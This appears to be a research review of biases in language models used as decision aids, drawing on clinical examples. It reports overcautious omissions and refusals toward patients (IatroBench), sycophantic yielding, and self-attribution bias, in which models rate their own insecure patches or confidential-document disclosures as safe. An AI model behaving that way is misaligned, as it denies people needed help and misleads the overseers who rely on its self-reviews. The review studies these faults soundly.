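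A user can frame a case more directly by stating a conclusion. Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026), in *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, tested this using 1,273 multiple-choice questions from a data set based on the US medical licensing exam, with GPT-4o-mini playing the patient. In the standard version, the patient described the case fully and neutrally. In the biased version, the patient believed a plausible wrong answer and emphasised whatever supported it, although the contrary facts were still meant to come up. After three rounds of conversation, the model being tested chose one of four answers.

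All six models were less accurate with the biased patient. GPT-4o fell from 82.3% correct to 73.8%, Gemini 1.5 Pro from 72.8% to 65.8%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo from 64.0% to 25.0%, the rate expected from guessing. Between 47% and 81% of the wrong answers matched the patient's belief, compared with the 33% expected if errors were spread evenly over the three wrong options.

Prompt instructions again had modest effects. Telling the models to consider all relevant medical aspects raised accuracy by 2.5 to 5.5 percentage points. Telling them to separate objective facts from the patient's opinions lowered accuracy in four of the six models, even though that instruction seems better suited to the problem.

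Zuo and colleagues got larger gains by passing the finished conversation to a different model, o1-mini, for the final answer. With the biased patient, accuracy rose by 10 to 39 points for five of the models and fell by one point for GPT-4o. Much of the gain came from o1-mini being better at the questions, since accuracy also rose with the neutral patient. The biased patient still reduced accuracy by 5.5 to 14.8 points, compared with 2.1 points when o1-mini held the whole conversation itself. The reduction was probably larger because the transcript exposed o1-mini to both the patient's framing and the first model's responses to it.

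These are old models, and the simulated patients were more stubborn than most real ones, so the experiment is best read as a stress test. It is relevant to physicians because they also state diagnoses when they ask questions, as in "My pneumonia patient has a high D-dimer." This puts the model in a similar position, but a physician's diagnosis is harder to handle because it is usually better evidence than a patient's and deserves some weight.

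What the user asks for also affects the reply. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, gave four models (two versions of Claude, plus GPT 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) six business findings that show a correlation but cannot establish a cause. In one, companies that adopted AI had 15% lower labour costs, which could be because larger firms or certain industries adopt it more. Okumura asked for an academic examination of the data in one prompt and what management should do in the other. A reply counted as cautious if it named a specific problem, such as a confounding factor or reverse causation.

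92% to 100% of replies to the academic prompt were cautious, compared with 7% to 18% of replies to the request for advice. Nearly all the cautious advice came from one scenario, in which the user asked how to judge the finding. In the other five scenarios, the user asked for a recommendation or for help presenting one, and only 1 of 200 replies was cautious. When Okumura then asked the models to reconsider "from the perspective of causal relationships", 73% to 100% of the revised replies were cautious.

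The comparison is not quite fair, because the academic prompt also asked for the causal perspective. The models discussed causes when asked to and mostly left them out otherwise, which doesn't show that they reason differently about the same question. Still, a manager who doesn't know to ask about causation won't get the warning. Okumura's prompts were all in Japanese and concerned AI in business, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored the replies, including its own, so the percentages may not hold in medicine. The analogous precaution for the invented patient would be to ask what the D-dimer result establishes before asking what to do about it.

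### When the model writes the frame

In all these experiments, the researchers controlled the wording, either directly or through a simulated patient. A decision aid also does much of the framing itself. It may summarise the case, choose and order the options, name the criteria for comparing them, and end with a plan that will go ahead unless someone objects.

Researchers have directly measured how models change the tone of summaries, which options they omit from clinical advice and how one-sidedly they argue. The evidence on the order of options, criteria and defaults comes mostly from text that researchers wrote and gave to models. Applying this evidence to text a model wrote itself is a plausible inference, because the model's earlier words are part of the same context.

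When a model summarises a case, it can change the tone or emphasis. *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan et al., 2025) compared model-written summaries with the original news interviews and product reviews. The overall tone, which another model classified as positive, neutral or negative, changed in 21.9% of cases. Most changes were to or from neutral, and in reviews praise often became neutral description. In 5.9% of cases, the summaries leaned noticeably towards the beginning of the source. The models were small or old, and a change of tone may matter little in a product review, but it could matter in a patient summary. For example, "She has been largely immobile for a week with severe back pain" might become "recent back pain", which is accurate but omits the immobility that suggests a clot.

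Clinical advice commonly leaves out options the patient needs, and these omissions can be dangerous. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built the benchmark in *First, do NOHARM* from 100 real cases in which a doctor had written to a specialist for advice. Physicians rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, by how much good or harm each would do. Depending on the model, following its advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, compared with 37% for doing nothing. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Failing to suggest a scan for the invented patient would be an error of this kind.

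In that study, general-purpose models did better when asked for complete recommendations, but specialised tools that look up medical sources did worse. Wu and colleagues also had physicians change details of each case without altering the right course of action. Every model performed worse on the changed cases, so models are sensitive to how someone describes a case even when the scenario is longer than two sentences.

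The options a model offers can also depend on who seems to be asking. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) includes pairs of prompts in which a patient and a doctor ask about much the same problem. In one pair, someone who has taken the sedative alprazolam for three years has ten days of pills left and cannot see a psychiatrist for six weeks. Stopping suddenly can cause seizures. When the patient asked how to reduce the dose, Claude Opus refused to provide a schedule in all five graded replies, although it warned of the danger and suggested ways to get an emergency prescription. When a psychiatrist asked, it provided a schedule all five times.

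Across five models and 22 pairs, replies to patients omitted more than replies to doctors. The average difference on a scale from 0 to 4 was 0.38 points when Claude Opus scored the replies and 0.22 when a separate model did. The cases were ones where caution and medical need conflict. The two versions differed in tone and clinical detail as well as in who was asking, so the difference can't be attributed to the doctor's title alone. A caseworker or junior staff member who writes informally might also get a shorter list of options than a specialist would, but that is an extrapolation.

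A question may leave out a better option. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) describes an experiment that added a compromise and a reframed alternative to moral dilemmas with two options. People and most models then chose the compromise more often than any other option, though rarely when human safety was at stake. A physician who asks the model whether a patient has pneumonia or a clot sets up a similar choice. The patient could have both, and the physician can start antibiotics and also order a scan.

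A model may keep its recommendation even when it is later shown an option it missed. *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?* (2026) includes a test of this on 150 requests for car-buying advice. In a fresh context, each of six models compared its own recommendation with an alternative listed by an online community, without being told where either came from. The models preferred the alternative in only 1.9% to 6.5% of cases, counting only cases where it won in both orders of presentation. The original recommendations may have been good, or the models may have applied the same questionable criteria twice, since a fresh context removes the earlier answer but doesn't change the model's preferences. The test cannot distinguish these explanations.

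**Ordering the options.** A model may favour an option because of its position in a list, so researchers routinely shuffle the options or present them in both orders. A model's own ranking therefore probably influences its later comparison, but none of these studies isolates that effect. The order also depends on what the model prioritises. In the invented case, the model ranked the diagnoses by likelihood, which put pneumonia first. Ranking them by how dangerous they are to miss could have put the clot first, even with the same facts and probabilities.

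**Naming the criteria.** A model that compares plans by how soon treatment can start will favour antibiotics, and one that compares them by the worst possible mistake will favour the scan. The nearest evidence comes from *Framing Matters* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which rewrote moral, medical, legal and personal dilemmas to emphasise different values or time horizons, or to use more vivid detail. Each version was written to push the model away from its original choice, and on average the choice changed in 28.6% of cases.

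That average overstates the effect of emphasis, because plain paraphrases changed about 18% of choices in the three small models for which Hwang and colleagues give full results. Emphasising other values changed 36% to 47% of those models' choices, compared with 18% to 22% for the matching paraphrases. Vivid detail had no more effect than a paraphrase. Time horizon had its largest effect in medical triage, where framing the rejected option around the short term and the chosen one around the long term changed 55% to 79% of choices.

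Some of the rewriting may also have changed the facts. In one example, a post with "harmful ideology" becomes "a contested idea raising an open debate", and a reader could reasonably treat the two differently.

A model can also select arguments that favour a position it already holds. Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, made six recent models take sides on 220 contested questions, from student debt to software design. In a fresh context, a simulated user then leaned towards one side and asked for help thinking the question through. The models criticised the user's position one-sidedly in 46% of replies when the user disagreed with the side the model had taken, compared with 16% when the user agreed. Of the replies that criticised the user's position, 85% did not disclose that the model had a view.

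The same models could argue either side almost equally well on request, but they differed a great deal in how they gave advice on public policy. Some followed the user's opinion, one pushed its own, and two usually declined to reach a verdict. These questions had no right answer, unlike the question of whether a patient has pneumonia or a clot. But a physician who reads only the model's reasons for its first choice could also get a one-sided argument. Asking separately for the best case for each diagnosis may produce a fairer set of arguments.

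**Setting a default.** A reply that ends "Plan: start antibiotics and reassess tomorrow" creates a default, an option that takes effect unless someone changes it. Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026), in *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, measured how strongly models follow defaults in two economic games. In one, four players each decide how much to take from a shared resource, from 0 to 30 units. The researchers filled in a value in advance and calculated its pull:

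pull = P(model chooses the value | the value is the default) − P(model chooses the value | no default)

In this game, the average pull toward the default across seven models was positive for all six values tested, including 26, which the researchers chose because no sensible strategy recommends it. The same model could follow a default closely under one wording and almost ignore it under another. Telling the model to "select whatever number you prefer" weakened the pull, while "The system suggests" strengthened it in this game but not in the other.

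In earlier experiments, *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (2025) found that most of the models tested accepted defaults more often than people did, even when the default was not the best choice. Gemini 1.5 Pro always declined them. Neither study used a default that the model had written itself. If the effect carries over to such defaults, a plan phrased as "antibiotics are one option, pending a scan" would restrict later answers less than one phrased as an instruction.

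### Similar lists for different users

A doctor who overlooks clots affects only their own patients, but a widely used model that does so could affect patients in many hospitals at once if it gives every user much the same list. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) tested models on 100 open-ended requests, using settings that encourage variety. For 79% of the requests, the average similarity between answers from the same model was above 0.8, on a scale where identical texts score 1. Different models also produced very similar answers, sometimes with long passages in common.

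A second model may not provide an independent check on the first. *Reach Into The CHOIR* (2026) uses the term "false plurality" for several systems that seem to offer independent views but give answers from the same narrow part of the possible range. Models can also agree because each has reached a sound answer, and readers can't tell which has happened from how similar the texts are.

Different models may be becoming less alike. Qiu (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, compared 18 models on 25 measures of content, vocabulary, grammar, structure and style. Between 2024 and 2026, answers from the same model became more similar on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly, while answers from different models grew further apart on 14 of 21. Qiu also found that the usual single-number similarity score can exaggerate how alike different models are. These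 results suggest that consulting a second model now adds more variety than it used to, while asking the same model again adds less.

However, much of that variety is in wording and structure, and Qiu found that models still tend to say similar things in different words. None of these three studies compares lists of diagnoses. Some similarity between those lists is desirable, because the right list for a patient does not depend on who asks. The danger is that if two models both leave out the clot, a physician who uses one to check the other will be more confident in an incomplete list.

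## How a first answer biases the model's next judgement

Bessis and colleagues had a model rate guilt halfway through a criminal case and found that its final rating changed, but they could not tell whether the first rating had caused the change. To find out, an experimenter has to ask the same question twice and control whether the model can see its first answer. Psychologists can't do this with people, who remember what they said, but an experimenter can delete a language model's first answer from its context.

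### Showing and hiding the first answer

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, built an experiment on this difference. Most of the researchers work at Google DeepMind, and a journal version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026. The 2025 preprint describes the procedure and gives these results:

1. The model answers a question with two options, such as whether a named city lies at latitude 16.8 or 25.3. It may reply only with "a" or "b". The researchers record the probability it gave each option, which serves as its confidence. The model never sees that number.
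2. A second prompt repeats the question and either displays the first answer or replaces it with "xx".
3. The same prompt passes on advice from another language model, along with that model's accuracy, from 50% to 100%. The advice agrees with the first answer, opposes it or is blank. No such adviser existed, and the researchers chose what it recommended.
4. The model gives a final answer. The researchers record its confidence in the option it chose first, whichever option it now prefers.

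This makes 36 combinations of display, advice and accuracy. The main tests used Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small open model from Google, which answered 2,000 questions under each combination. The researchers first calibrated its confidence on 40,000 other questions.

Across all types of advice, the model's final answer differed from its first in 32.5% of cases when it could not see the first answer and 13.1% when it could. When the advice opposed the first answer, these figures rose to 85.0% and 39.2%. When the advice was blank or supportive, the model never changed an answer it could see.

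Some of this stability is useful. Judging from the averages, when the model couldn't see its first answer and received no advice, it changed its answer about 12% of the time because of random sampling and small differences in the prompt. A physician would not want a treatment plan to change one time in eight for no medical reason, and keeping the first answer in view prevents that.

The confidence scores are better evidence of bias. Showing the model its own answer raised its confidence in that answer by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. With blank advice, its confidence was on average 0.001 too high when the answer was hidden and 0.210 too high when it was visible. The visible answer contained no new information about the city, so the increase is choice-supportive bias.

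Kumaran and colleagues tested a simpler explanation, that the model just copies whatever answer it sees. They gave it a task it always gets right, picking the even number out of two. When they replaced its first answer with the wrong one, the model changed it 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when they left its own correct answer in place, so it was evidently processing the question again. But it still kept about a quarter of the wrong answers.

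The other possibility was that text in the context outweighs what a model learned in training. To test this, the researchers invented 400 cities and listed their latitudes in the prompt, so that the evidence was in the context too. The model still changed its answer less often when it could see that answer (17.2%) than when it couldn't (33.2%). The researchers report in the main text that this bias was about as large as the original one, but in a figure caption they describe it as significantly smaller.

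### How far advice should move an answer

To judge whether the model gave advice the right weight, Kumaran and colleagues compared it with an ideal observer that follows Bayes' rule. Let p be the confidence in the first answer and a the adviser's accuracy. If the adviser picks the other option, confidence in the first answer should become:

p(1 − a) / [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)a]

Suppose a model is 75% confident in one of two options, and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees. By Bayes' rule, the model's confidence should fall to (0.75 × 0.3) / (0.75 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.7), or about 56%. The model should be much less sure but keep its first choice. With two options, it should do so whenever its initial confidence is greater than the adviser's accuracy.

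When Gemma 3 12B's first answer was hidden, opposing advice moved its confidence an average of 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule prescribes. In the example, confidence should fall by about 0.19. A fall 2.58 times as large, or 0.48, would leave the model only 27% confident in its first answer, so it would switch to the answer of an adviser less reliable than itself.

Showing the model its earlier answer instead raises its confidence by about 0.21. If the model then gave the opposing advice its proper weight, its confidence would end at 0.77, slightly above the initial 0.75. But the model also overweighted opposing advice when its answer was visible, by a factor of 2.0 after the researchers subtracted the boost from seeing the answer. With both effects, its confidence would end at 0.75 + 0.21 − 2.0 × 0.1875, or about 0.59.

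| How the model treats the example | Final confidence in its first answer |
|---|---|
| Follows Bayes' rule | 0.56 |
| Overweights the advice, first answer hidden | 0.27 |
| Weighs the advice correctly, first answer visible | 0.77 |
| Overweights the advice, first answer visible | 0.59 |

These examples are only illustrative because the multipliers are averages over many questions and levels of accuracy. But a more detailed test with 10,000 questions per condition supports the reversal. When the model's first answer was hidden and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagreed with it, the model switched more than half the time unless its initial confidence was above 0.96. The correct threshold is 0.70. Even when the adviser was described as 50% accurate, which is no better than a coin toss, the model usually switched if its initial confidence was below 0.77.

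The last row of the table is close to the correct value because the two errors nearly cancel. They also partly cancelled in the experiment. Under opposing advice, Gemma's confidence was on average 0.300 too low when its first answer was hidden but only 0.086 too high when it was visible. Hiding a model's earlier answer can therefore make its response to a second opinion worse, because it removes only one of the two errors. Anyone who uses a fresh context to avoid choice-supportive bias should be careful about including a contrary opinion in it.

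Bayes' rule in this form assumes that the adviser's mistakes are independent of the model's, although the prompt described the adviser as trained on the same data. Shared mistakes would not justify the overreaction in the example. If the model is right on 75% of such questions, the adviser on 70% and both on 60%, instead of the 52.5% that independence implies, they disagree on 25% of questions. The model is right in 15 of every 25 disagreements, so its confidence should fall only to 0.60.

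### Other models in the same experiment

Three other models that could follow the advice also kept their answers more often when they could see those answers. The last column shows how far opposing advice moved the model's confidence when its answer was hidden, as a multiple of the correct change.

| Model | Reduction in changed answers when visible (percentage points) | Changed under opposing advice, hidden | Changed under opposing advice, visible | Overweighting |
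|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 19.4 | 85.0% | 39.2% | 2.58 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 16.7 | 73.8% | 39.2% | 3.40 |
| GPT-4o | 15.3 | 87.9% | 83.8% | 2.44 |
| o1-preview | 24.5 | 81.8% | 36.2% | Not measured |

The researchers gave GPT-4o and o1-preview a harder version of the latitude questions because GPT-4o got 93% of the original ones right. OpenAI does not reveal the probabilities behind o1-preview's answers, so the researchers could count how often it changed its answer but not measure its confidence. They also tested a small DeepSeek model, which changed its answer more often when the advice agreed with that answer (47.2%) than when the advice disagreed (33.7%). The model evidently could not use the advice, and they did not analyze it further.

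GPT-4o is an important exception to the pattern of cancelling errors. When it received no advice, seeing its first answer reduced how often it changed that answer from 35.2% to 0.7%. When it received opposing advice, seeing the answer made little difference, and its confidence ended 0.250 too low. A user could easily find that GPT-4o almost never changes its answer when asked to think again, but gives far too much weight to being told that someone disagrees.

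The pattern extends beyond questions about latitudes. The researchers fitted a statistical model to predict Gemma 3 12B's answers to four-option general-knowledge questions from its initial confidence, the advice it received and whether its first answer was visible. The same fitted model predicted Gemma's behaviour on school mathematics problems well.

### Does it matter whose answer it is?

In a further experiment, Kumaran and colleagues told Gemma 3 12B that the original answer came from another language model of similar size, and the bias disappeared. The final answer differed from the original in 31.3% of cases when the original was hidden and 33.2% when it was visible, a difference that could be chance. The researchers conclude that the model holds only to its own answers.

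That conclusion fits the data, but besides changing the label, the new prompt stated that the other model's accuracy was unknown, which is a reason to give its answer less weight. The original prompt had no such warning about Gemma's own answer.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested whether a model's confidence in an answer depends on who appears to have given it. It placed each option from multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects in either the model's turn or the user's. The paper then measured the model's confidence that the option was correct, using the probability of the word "true", a percentage the model was asked to give, and a phrase such as "somewhat high".

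Across six models with publicly downloadable weights, average confidence in an option was 16 to 27 percentage points higher when the option appeared in the model's turn, depending on the method. The effect also appeared when the questions had no listed options. In the multiple-choice questions, the researchers put each of the four options in the model's turn, so most of the model's "own" answers were ones it would not have chosen. A model can therefore treat an answer as its own because of where it appears in the conversation, even if somebody else put it there.

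A much larger survey, *Labels, Sources and Routes* (Satla and Nagaraj, 2026), found that models only slightly favored answers labeled as their own. It gave models proposed answers and changed only a line stating who had written them. Averaged over 40 model versions, the same text scored 0.105 points higher on a seven-point reliability scale when the line named the model itself instead of another model. The survey also tested whether models would correct wrong answers, and in the matched cases all 34 versions corrected every one under either label.

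Scores on the correction test were perfect, so it may have been too easy to reveal a difference. But it does show that a model can rate its own answer slightly higher and still correct it. The bias may also differ in size between the two studies because a line naming the author has less effect than placing the text in the model's turn. Neither study tests this directly, and Kumaran and colleagues removed the whole bias by changing the wording.

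### Stubbornness and yielding in the same model

Users sometimes find that a model defends a bad answer, and at other times that it abandons a good one as soon as they object. Kumaran and colleagues' results suggest that these faults have separate causes and can occur in the same conversation. A visible first answer raises the model's confidence before it considers anything new. Opposing advice then reduces that confidence by more than it should. Whether the model stays or switches depends on how confident it was at first, how reliable the adviser is supposed to be and whether the first answer is still in the context.

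Either error could harm the invented patient. If the model can see its first diagnosis, it may keep its estimate for pneumonia too high after the D-dimer result. But if the physician adds that a colleague suspects a clot, the model may abandon pneumonia too readily, even if the colleague hasn't seen the X-ray. Both replies would include a plausible explanation, so the physician might not notice that the colleague's opinion influenced the model more than the test did.

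Yielding to this kind of advice differs somewhat from sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the view a user expresses. A sycophantic model should overreact to agreement as well as disagreement, but when Gemma 3 12B couldn't see its own answer, it gave opposing advice 2.58 times its proper weight and supporting advice only 1.095 times. Sycophancy also can't explain why a model's confidence rises when it sees its own answer and nobody has commented on it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models were less confident in an answer when it came from the user, whereas deference to the user would make them more confident.

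The two may still share a cause. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings, which can reward agreement, may make models too deferential to anyone who contradicts them. In ordinary conversations, users also apply several kinds of pressure at once. *Not One Belief* (2026) points out that studies of sycophancy usually combine a user's stance ("I think you are wrong") with the answer the user proposes. The latitude experiment gave the model an answer and an accuracy figure but no objection from the user. A physician who writes "I don't agree, I think it's a clot" supplies an objection and an alternative but no accuracy figure, so the 2.58 can't predict how far the model will move.

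*Not One Belief* cites earlier work in which asking "Are you sure?", without suggesting another answer, made models change their answers and lowered their accuracy. Repeating that question until the answer stops changing is therefore a poor way to check a recommendation.

### How a choice affects descriptions of the options

A model can also be biased in how it describes the options it chose and rejected. In people, this choice-supportive bias often appears as faulty memory. Someone who has chosen between two cars may later credit the chosen car with advantages that belonged to the other. Zhuang, Cao and colleagues (2025) adapted experiments on this bias for language models in *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators*, presented at the AAAI conference. They tested 19 models from the GPT, Claude, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, 17 of them on a memory task.

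In the memory task, a model chose one option from each of five pairs. Each option had ten features, such as "very comfortable seats" or "unidentified rattling sound". Later in the same conversation, the model was given a list of features, some new, and was asked which option each belonged to. The original descriptions were still in its context, so a mistake could not be due to forgetting in the human sense.

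Most models attributed positive features more accurately when those features belonged to the option they had chosen. A model that tends to credit good features to its choice will get the chosen option's advantages right and the rejected option's wrong. The pattern for negative features was less consistent. GPT models tended to assign those to the chosen option too, which suggests that choosing an option made them more likely to attribute any feature to it, not just good ones.

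Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no significant choice-supportive bias in the memory task. Most models recognised new features as new, so they could not attribute them to either option. Within a model family, larger models were generally less biased.

Zhuang and colleagues designed a second task that does not rely on recall. A model chose between two job candidates, each with three positive, three negative and three neutral characteristics assigned at random. An evaluating model then received the candidates and the decision and interpreted the neutral characteristics. GPT-4o scored each interpretation from −5 (unfavourable) to 5 (favourable). Each of the 19 models completed the task 50 times.

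Most models interpreted the chosen candidate's neutral characteristics favourably or neutrally, and all of them interpreted the rejected candidate's unfavourably. Llama 3.1 70B came closest to neutral for the chosen candidate and showed the least bias overall. The same pattern appeared in four other kinds of decision, including healthcare decisions. The hiring task was also given to 284 people, most of whom had or were studying for a degree. Their average scores were 2.11 for the chosen candidate and −2.17 for the rejected one, and many of the models were less biased than these participants.

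This task has a weakness that the memory task does not. A model presumably chose the candidate whose other traits it preferred, and those traits could affect how anyone interprets the neutral ones. "Works independently" may sound better in a candidate with an excellent record than in one with a history of missed deadlines. Some of the difference between the scores could come from the reasons for the choice rather than the choice itself. Assigning the decision at random would separate these effects.

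Zhuang and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of ownership by changing "was chosen" to "was chosen by you" in the prompt. The chosen candidate's score rose from 2.30 to 3.50, and the rejected candidate's fell from −1.6 to −2.3. This is weak evidence that the new wording strengthened the bias, although it may well have done so. The researchers tested the difference between candidates under each wording but did not test the change between wordings, and the reported standard error for the first score is 2.09, larger than the increase.

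In a decision aid, a biased description of the options may matter more than the choice itself. If a caseworker asks a model to compare two applications after it has recommended one, the model may criticise details of the other that it would otherwise have called neutral. This bias is harder to notice than a change in a probability, because each sentence can be a defensible interpretation.

### What happens inside the model

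These experiments measure a model's output. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) studied 22 open-weight models to look for the internal process by which an earlier answer influences a later one. The models range from 0.5 billion to 73 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns during training.

Armstrong chose 120 subjects, such as chess, tomatoes and lawyers, and wrote six yes-or-no questions about each. The questions about chess included whether it is a sport and whether it is mainly a hobby. Pairing the questions in both orders gave 3,600 pairs. For each pair, Armstrong filled in the model's answer to the first question, with "yes" in one conversation and "no" in another, and measured the effect on its answer to the second. The two conversations differed by only that one token, so it must have caused any difference between the second answers.

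The measure of the effect is the coupling, κ. It uses the log-odds ℓ of answering "yes" to the second question, which is log P(yes) − log P(no):

κ(q₁, q₂) = ℓ(q₂ | first answer yes) − ℓ(q₂ | first answer no)

If the chance of a second "yes" is 80% after a first "yes" and 50% after a first "no", the log-odds are 1.39 and 0, and the coupling is their difference, 1.39. A coupling of zero means the first answer had no effect, and a negative coupling means a first "yes" made a second "yes" less likely.

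Changing the first answer changed the probability of a second "yes" by an average of 6 to 22 percentage points in 21 of the 22 models, and by 71 points in the other, the very small Qwen3-0.6B. Some influence is reasonable, since calling chess a sport is a reason not to call it mainly a hobby. Armstrong's measure therefore includes both sensible consistency and bias, and the study does not separate them.

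A model represents each token as a long list of numbers, and successive layers add to those numbers. Armstrong recorded this list at the first answer, once for "yes" and once for "no", and subtracted one from the other. Armstrong calls the resulting pattern of increases and decreases the commitment direction for that question. If two questions had similar directions, the answer to one tended to push the answer to the other the same way. This coupling correlated with the similarity of the directions at 0.43 to 0.85 across the models, on subjects that Armstrong had not used to select the layer.

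Much of each direction turned out to be common to all the questions. Armstrong averaged the directions to get one shared direction per model and then removed it:

h′ = h − [(h · u) − m]u

Here h is the list of numbers for a token, u is the shared direction scaled to length 1, h · u is how far h extends along that direction, and m is the average of h · u. The formula sets that component to m and leaves the rest of h unchanged. Armstrong applied it in the layers where information about the first answer passes to later tokens.

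Removing the shared direction left at most 17% of the coupling in every model, while removing a random direction from the instruction-tuned models left 75% to 106%. This is strong evidence that the shared direction is needed for the effect, because Armstrong removed it and observed the result instead of relying on a correlation.

The direction did not always push answers towards agreement. In 15 of the 19 instruction-tuned models, fewer than half of the pairs had a positive coupling. The sign of the coupling could also depend on the general instructions at the start of the conversation. In one version of Qwen3-4B, 12% of couplings were positive when the instructions described the model as a person answering a survey, and 81% were positive when they described it as a helpful assistant. A first answer can bias a later one either way, and a test result under one set of instructions may not hold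 under another.

Removing the direction from every token damaged some models. Gemma-2-27B became far worse at predicting ordinary text and lost 23 percentage points on a general-knowledge test. Most of the damage came from changing the first token of the text, which receives a large share of the attention in many models. Removing the direction from every token except the first raised perplexity (a measure of text prediction where lower is better) by at most 1.3% in 18 of the 19 instruction-tuned models, and still removed most of the coupling.

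Removing the direction also changed some of the models' answers to questions asked with no earlier answer to influence them. In 16 of the 19 models, at least 90% of those answers stayed the same, but in Qwen3-1.7B only 60% did. The direction seems to carry part of a model's general tendency to answer yes or no. Armstrong recommends against using the method in practice without testing it on the task in question. The method also requires access to the model's internal numbers, which a hospital using a commercial service won't have. Fine-tuning a model against the bias would require control over its training.

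Armstrong's study does not show that this direction causes the choice-supportive bias in Kumaran and colleagues' experiment. Armstrong measured how an answer affects a different question, whereas Kumaran and colleagues asked the same question again. Armstrong also placed the first answer only in the model's turn. A "yes" from the user might produce the same direction, which would mean the direction represents the answer rather than the model's ownership of it.

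### Longer answers and newer models

Armstrong's models could answer only yes or no, and Kumaran and colleagues' models could answer only with an option's label, but a clinical recommendation usually includes reasons. A paragraph arguing for pneumonia might make the model stick to that diagnosis more strongly than a one-word answer would. It might also expose a faulty step that the model could correct on a second reading. These experiments can't show which effect is larger.

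Armstrong's first answers were also planted, so some were answers the model would never have given. In real use, the earlier answer is usually one the model was already inclined to give, so a second answer may agree with it even in a fresh context. *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026) describes an experiment in which models answered a question directly, then solved it again with full step-by-step reasoning, and often reached the same wrong answer. Extra reasoning therefore does not guarantee a fresh assessment, and a mistake that persists through it may come from the model's training.

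Most of the models in these studies are also old or small. The largest in Armstrong's study has 73 billion parameters, and Armstrong switched off step-by-step reasoning in the models that offered it. Zhuang and colleagues' tests date from the time of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. They found that larger models are less biased, but that doesn't mean the strongest current models are free of the problem. In the latitude experiment, the reduction in changed answers was larger for o1-preview, an early reasoning model, than for GPT-4o, though o1-preview answered only 150 questions per condition.

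Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues provide the most relevant result for newer commercial models. They repeated their test on GPT-5.2 and found that its confidence in an option was 8 to 22 percentage points higher when the option was in its own turn, depending on how they measured confidence. Part of the bias therefore persists in a model far more capable than GPT-4o. But the test used exam questions with a single correct answer, and it measured only confidence, not whether GPT-5.2 would refuse to revise a recommendation after new evidence.

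A model's stated confidence does not reliably show whether its answer is correct. In a follow-up study, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), models answered a question and rated their confidence. Each model then saw its answer again and decided whether to give it to an imaginary user or reply "I don't know". Among four models that did not use step-by-step reasoning, stated confidence generally predicted this later decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right. The probabilities the models gave to each option predicted correctness better than stated confidence did.

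Four reasoning models, including a preview of Gemini Flash 3, also showed the gap between commitment and correctness. If the physician asks how confident the model is that the patient has pneumonia, an answer of "90%" may therefore mainly mean that the model will keep its diagnosis.

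## How models review and continue their own earlier decisions

A physician who doubts the model's stated confidence could ask it to check its plan for mistakes instead. Some software does this automatically. For example, a coding assistant may write a change to a program and then judge whether the change is safe to use. This check helps little unless the model rates its own bad work lower than its good work.

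### Reviewing work in the same conversation

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested whether a model's rating of a piece of work depends on where the work appears. Ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI gave ratings in three settings:

1. In a fresh context, the work appears in the user's message, and nothing in the layout suggests that the model produced it.
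2. In the same turn, the model produces the work and rates it within a single reply.
3. In a later turn, the work appears in the model's previous turn, and the user then asks for a rating.

Much of the work was computer code. The models wrote patches, small changes meant to fix a program, and rated them out of 10 for correctness. They also rated the risk of patches with security flaws and decided whether to approve them. In simulated office tasks, such as dealing with email, they rated the risk of actions like sending a confidential document outside the company. Smaller tests used essays and multiple-choice questions.

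The models tended to rate the same work as more correct or less risky when it appeared as their own. In one of the code settings, this made them five times as likely to approve an insecure patch. In the email simulation, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of disclosing confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context, but 0 when the disclosure appeared as its own action. Such complete reversals were uncommon, but they were five to ten times as common as reversals in the opposite direction.

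The code task gives the best measure of accuracy, because automated tests can establish whether a patch works. Khullar and colleagues measured how well the ratings separated working patches from failing ones, using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). This equals the chance that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counting as half:

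AUC = P(r_w > r_f) + ½ P(r_w = r_f)

Here r_w is the working patch's rating and r_f is the failing patch's. An AUC of 1 means that every working patch outranks every failing one, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. When GPT-5 rated its own patches, the AUC was 0.99 in a fresh context, 0.92 in a later turn and 0.89 in the same turn. Ignoring ties, this means GPT-5 rated the failing patch above the working one in about 1%, 8% and 11% of pairs, respectively.

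GPT-5's AUC fell because its ratings rose more for failing patches than for working ones. Adding two points to every rating would have kept the patches in the same order and left the AUC unchanged. Suppose a failing patch gets 4 in a fresh context and a working patch gets 8, and those ratings rise to 8 and 9 when the patches appear as the model's own. A team that approves everything rated 7 or higher would then use both patches instead of only the working one.

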